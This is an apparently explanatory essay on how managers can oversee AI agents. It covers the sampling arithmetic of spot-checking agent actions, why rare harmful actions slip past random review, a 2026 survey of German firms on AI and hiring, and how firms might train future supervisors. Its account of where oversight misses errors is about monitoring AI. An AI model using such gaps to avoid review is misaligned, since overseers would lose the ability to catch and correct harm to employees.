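Doubling the number of people on the team cuts the number of agents the manager can supervise by more than two-thirds, because she sets aside time for the people first. If she gives the agents priority instead, the employees lose the conversations in which they might have mentioned a hurt wrist or an outside job offer.

If an agent takes 500 actions a week and five are wrong, a manager who checks a random tenth of the actions has a 41% chance of seeing at least one error in a given week and an 88% chance over four weeks. That is quick enough to discover that the agent keeps misfiling invoices. But if one of the five errors is an unjustified warning to an employee, there is a 90% chance that she won't see it. She therefore has to sort the actions by how much harm they could do and check all the serious ones, which is feasible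 only if there are few of them.

Employers don't seem to be planning for more supervisors. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had instead predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to oversee AI.

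In an experiment within the survey, managers considered either routine tasks or tasks requiring judgement. Those who considered tasks requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, and firms may behave differently when an agent costs a fraction of a salary.

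If agents take over routine tasks, firms will also train fewer people who could supervise the agents later. Beginners have traditionally learned a job through its simpler parts, and Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers without that stage. An employer can keep some routine work for beginners even where an agent would be faster, and have them check the agent's work on similar tasks as they learn. The employer loses some output now, but without this training, future managers may lack the experience to recognize an agent's mistakes even when they have time to review its work.
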